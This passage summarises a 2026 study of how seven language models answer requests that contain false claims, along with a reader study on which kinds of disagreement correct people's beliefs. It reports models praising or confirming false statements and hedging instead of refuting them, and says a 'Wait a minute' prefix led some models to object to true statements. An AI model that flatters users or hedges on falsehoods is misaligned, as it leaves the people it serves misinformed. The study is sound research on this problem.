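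A correct explanation can also fail if readers don't notice that the model disagrees with them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to requests that contain a false statement. In a typical request, a student asks for study materials on sunspots and says that they increase every hundred years. Across five languages, 65% of responses contained some disagreement, but usually fewer than half of those said outright that the statement was wrong. The others hedged, for example by calling it an "oversimplification". Many responses also praised or confirmed the statement, usually before disagreeing with it.

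The researchers then showed responses to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. Participants rated the accuracy of a false statement, read a model's response to it, listed three search terms they would use, and rated the statement again. Listing search terms disguised the study's purpose and gave people a reason to read the response as a student would. Each person saw one kind of response: an explicit refutation, indirect disagreement, indirect disagreement after some affirmation, or affirmation alone.

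Only explicit refutation reliably made English and German speakers' judgements more accurate. Even then, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect disagreement, both figures were about 29%. The responses to these requests averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three expressed disagreement.

Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect disagreement had a reliable corrective effect. They may interpret polite disagreement differently, but they also had more education than the others. The groups were small (about 25 people per language and kind of response, if the researchers divided them evenly), so the difference may also be due to chance.

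The same study tried starting each response with "Wait a minute" to make models disagree more clearly. The models then challenged false statements more often and hedged or praised less, but some also began to object to true statements.
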